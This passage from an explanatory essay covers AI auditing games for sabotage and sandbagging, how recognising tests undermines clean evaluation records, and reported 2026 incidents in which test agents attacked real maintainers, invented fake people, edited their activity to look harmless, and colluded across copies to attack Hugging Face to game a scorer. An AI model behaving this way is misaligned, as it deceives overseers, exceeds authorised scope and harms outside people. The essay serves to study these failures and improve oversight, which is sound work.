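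| Treutlein and colleagues | Sabotage of Anthropic's work, in three of five models | One researcher with an automated auditor, two hours | All five judged correctly |

The saboteurs were easy to catch partly because nobody had trained them to hide. Even so, the automated auditor identified only one of the three by itself. It produced about 2,100 transcripts for each model, and averaging the scores hid clear examples of sabotage. The researcher found these examples by reading the transcripts with the worst scores. Treutlein and colleagues also note that the harmless models in their game behaved worse than Anthropic's released models, and that the scores alone would have exposed the saboteurs if they had been compared with a released model.

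False alarms were the larger problem in the sandbagging game. The other team had given some harmless models unusual behaviors, and when the auditors weren't allowed to train the models, they flagged all three harmless ones and missed one of the two sandbaggers. If winning had depended only on catching sandbaggers, an auditor could have won by flagging every model, so Taylor and colleagues also required the auditors to identify the harmless models correctly. They don't claim to have measured a detection rate, since they had only ten models over two games and a single auditing team.

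More access to the model didn't reliably help the agent on AuditBench. The best tools only sent text to the model, in large and varied batches. Tools that read or altered the model's activations helped with some models, but one such tool, meant to make the model more honest, lowered the agent's success to 22%. Extra access had often failed to help with jailbreaks too.

How the trainers had instilled the behaviour mattered more. If they had used documents describing the behaviour, the agent's best tool worked in over 80% of attempts. If they had used example conversations, the same tool helped much less, and its advantage largely disappeared when they had also used the stronger of two methods to train the model not to confess. In a real case, nobody knows how the behaviour arose or which of these rates applies as a result. Taylor and colleagues think a model that sandbags for reasons of its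 own could be easier to catch than theirs, because it might reveal its reasoning, or harder, because it might adapt.

### When the model recognises a test

None of these games included a model that misbehaves in real use but behaves well once it detects an audit, a gap that Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge in their work. One of their saboteurs came close to this behavior. When ordered to deploy a model without permission, it reasoned about whether the situation was real, concluded that refusing would earn it trust if this was a test, and refused. The auditor still caught it because the auditor could read this reasoning, which also mentioned a hidden goal of sabotage.

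Recognising tests can make a clean record nearly worthless. Suppose a model recognises a share r of its tests and behaves perfectly in those, and misbehaves in real use at rate p. The rate that testers see is then

$$p_{\text{observed}} = (1 - r)\,p$$

After 1,000 tests without a failure, the rule of three puts the failure rate in testing at no more than about 0.3%. If the model recognises none of the tests, the same limit applies to p, its failure rate when it doesn't recognise a test. If it recognises 99% of them and never fails on those, p could be as high as 30%. More tests of the same kind lower the limit only slowly, and the tester usually doesn't know r, the share of tests the model recognises.

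OpenAI reports better alignment scores for GPT-6 Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol, but notes that evaluation awareness limits what those scores show. In one test, OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 tasks from its own programming work, and Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. Tasks from real work are presumably harder to recognise as tests than invented ones.

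Even if a model does not recognise that it is being tested, a perfect score on one test may not carry over to another. According to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a blog post by the security company Socket, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Yet Astra's system card also describes independent evaluations in which the model attempted simulated attacks on open-source maintainers and created fake identities. The 0% applies only to the situations OpenAI chose, and differences between the tasks could explain the contrasting results even if Astra did not recognise any of them as tests.

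Test recognition also matters more because models sometimes get it wrong. An agent that mistakes the real world for a test may do things there that it would otherwise avoid.

### AISI's unrequested attacks

In late July 2026, AISI was measuring how well seven models could attack simulated computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) documents 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took against real people and organisations on the internet, across 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. A human reviewer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

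This misuse test measured what a capable human attacker could do with the models, so AISI had switched off the developers' filters for hacking requests and allowed internet access. In the template's terms, the attacker was a person and the model was that person's tool. The test did not account for an agent that chose other targets. According to OpenAI, AISI had authorised the agents to attack only the simulated networks, but nobody had told them how they could and could not use the open internet.

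Seventeen of the 19 actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. The actions occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) and one of Sol's 35 (3%). These rates are poor estimates of how often either model would do this again, because they treat the runs as independent trials when they were not. Most of the actions belonged to one long effort by one agent, and later agents found and reused accounts and materials that an earlier agent had left behind.

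The incident can be read as having no attacker. The agents were trying to solve the challenge AISI had set them, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt made the challenge appear unsolvable within the rules. Willison (2026) describes AISI as having accidentally attacked other organisations, which puts the responsibility on the people who ran the test. On this reading, the cause was a badly specified, unusually hard task, and the remedy is to write better tasks.

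In the other reading, the agent is an insider. In some runs it behaved this way even though it had the instructions to solve the challenge as intended. When someone publicly questioned its code, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considered this the clearest example it had seen of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions.

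Knowing what the agent believed would help to decide between them. If it believed the maintainer was part of a fictional exercise, it misjudged where the exercise ended, but if it knew he was real, it chose to deceive someone to finish a task. AISI says the evidence so far is mixed. It has nevertheless concluded that its own evaluations should assume a capable model may try to act beyond its remit, and should limit in advance how far the model could get.

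### The Hugging Face incident

Earlier the same month, OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model has to break into software through a particular flaw and retrieve data as proof. OpenAI meant each agent to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

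Many of these agents had unintentionally impossible tasks. They wanted a passing score anyway, and went to Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. METR found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the other agents. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board around that time quickly took part. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the discussion of the report on LessWrong, quotes one agent that judged the activity malicious and did not take part.

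The table sets these findings against what a tester would normally write down for an outside attacker.

| Part | Typical outside attacker | What METR found |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Something of value in the system under attack | A passing score; Hugging Face was only a source of clues |
| Knowledge | Facts about the defence | A false belief about how the scorer worked |
| Access | One person's accounts and tools | Whatever any agent had found and passed on |
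| Budget | A limit on each attacker | The pooled efforts of about 1,200 agents |
| Constraints | Rules that the attacker accepts or can't break | Isolation that the agents were meant to have and didn't |

The agents worked out within hours how to produce the right answers, but they falsely believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had included no such check, yet much of what the agents did next was an attempt to satisfy it. Threat modelers usually assume the attacker has true information, but an agent's mistakes about its situation can be just as dangerous.

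Pooling matters because it changes how the chances combine. In an invented example, an attack takes three discoveries, and each agent has one chance in a thousand of making each of them. Among 700 agents working alone, the chance that any one of them makes all three is less than one in a million. If they share what they find, the chance that somebody makes a given discovery is

$$1 - 0.999^{700} \approx 0.50$$

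and the chance that the group gets all three is 0.50³, or about 13%. A tester who had run single agents thousands of times might have seen nothing. METR believes the agents reached several milestones together that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone.

Some agents also agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would be useful to the rest. Such a sacrifice would look strange in an ordinary attacker. The older assumption of a rational adversary could still describe the group, but it would have mispredicted individual agents.

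METR's account has limits. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they say are often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts they examined contained small alterations made by the agents, and they can't rule out having missed others. OpenAI defined the period under investigation and could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where noted. A commenter on LessWrong criticises OpenAI for demanding such restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation.

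The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions METR thinks outsiders should answer after an incident like this, including whether copies of a model colluded, whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. METR could answer the first. The other two were outside the scope of its investigation, so we don't know what these agents would have refused to do for a passing score.
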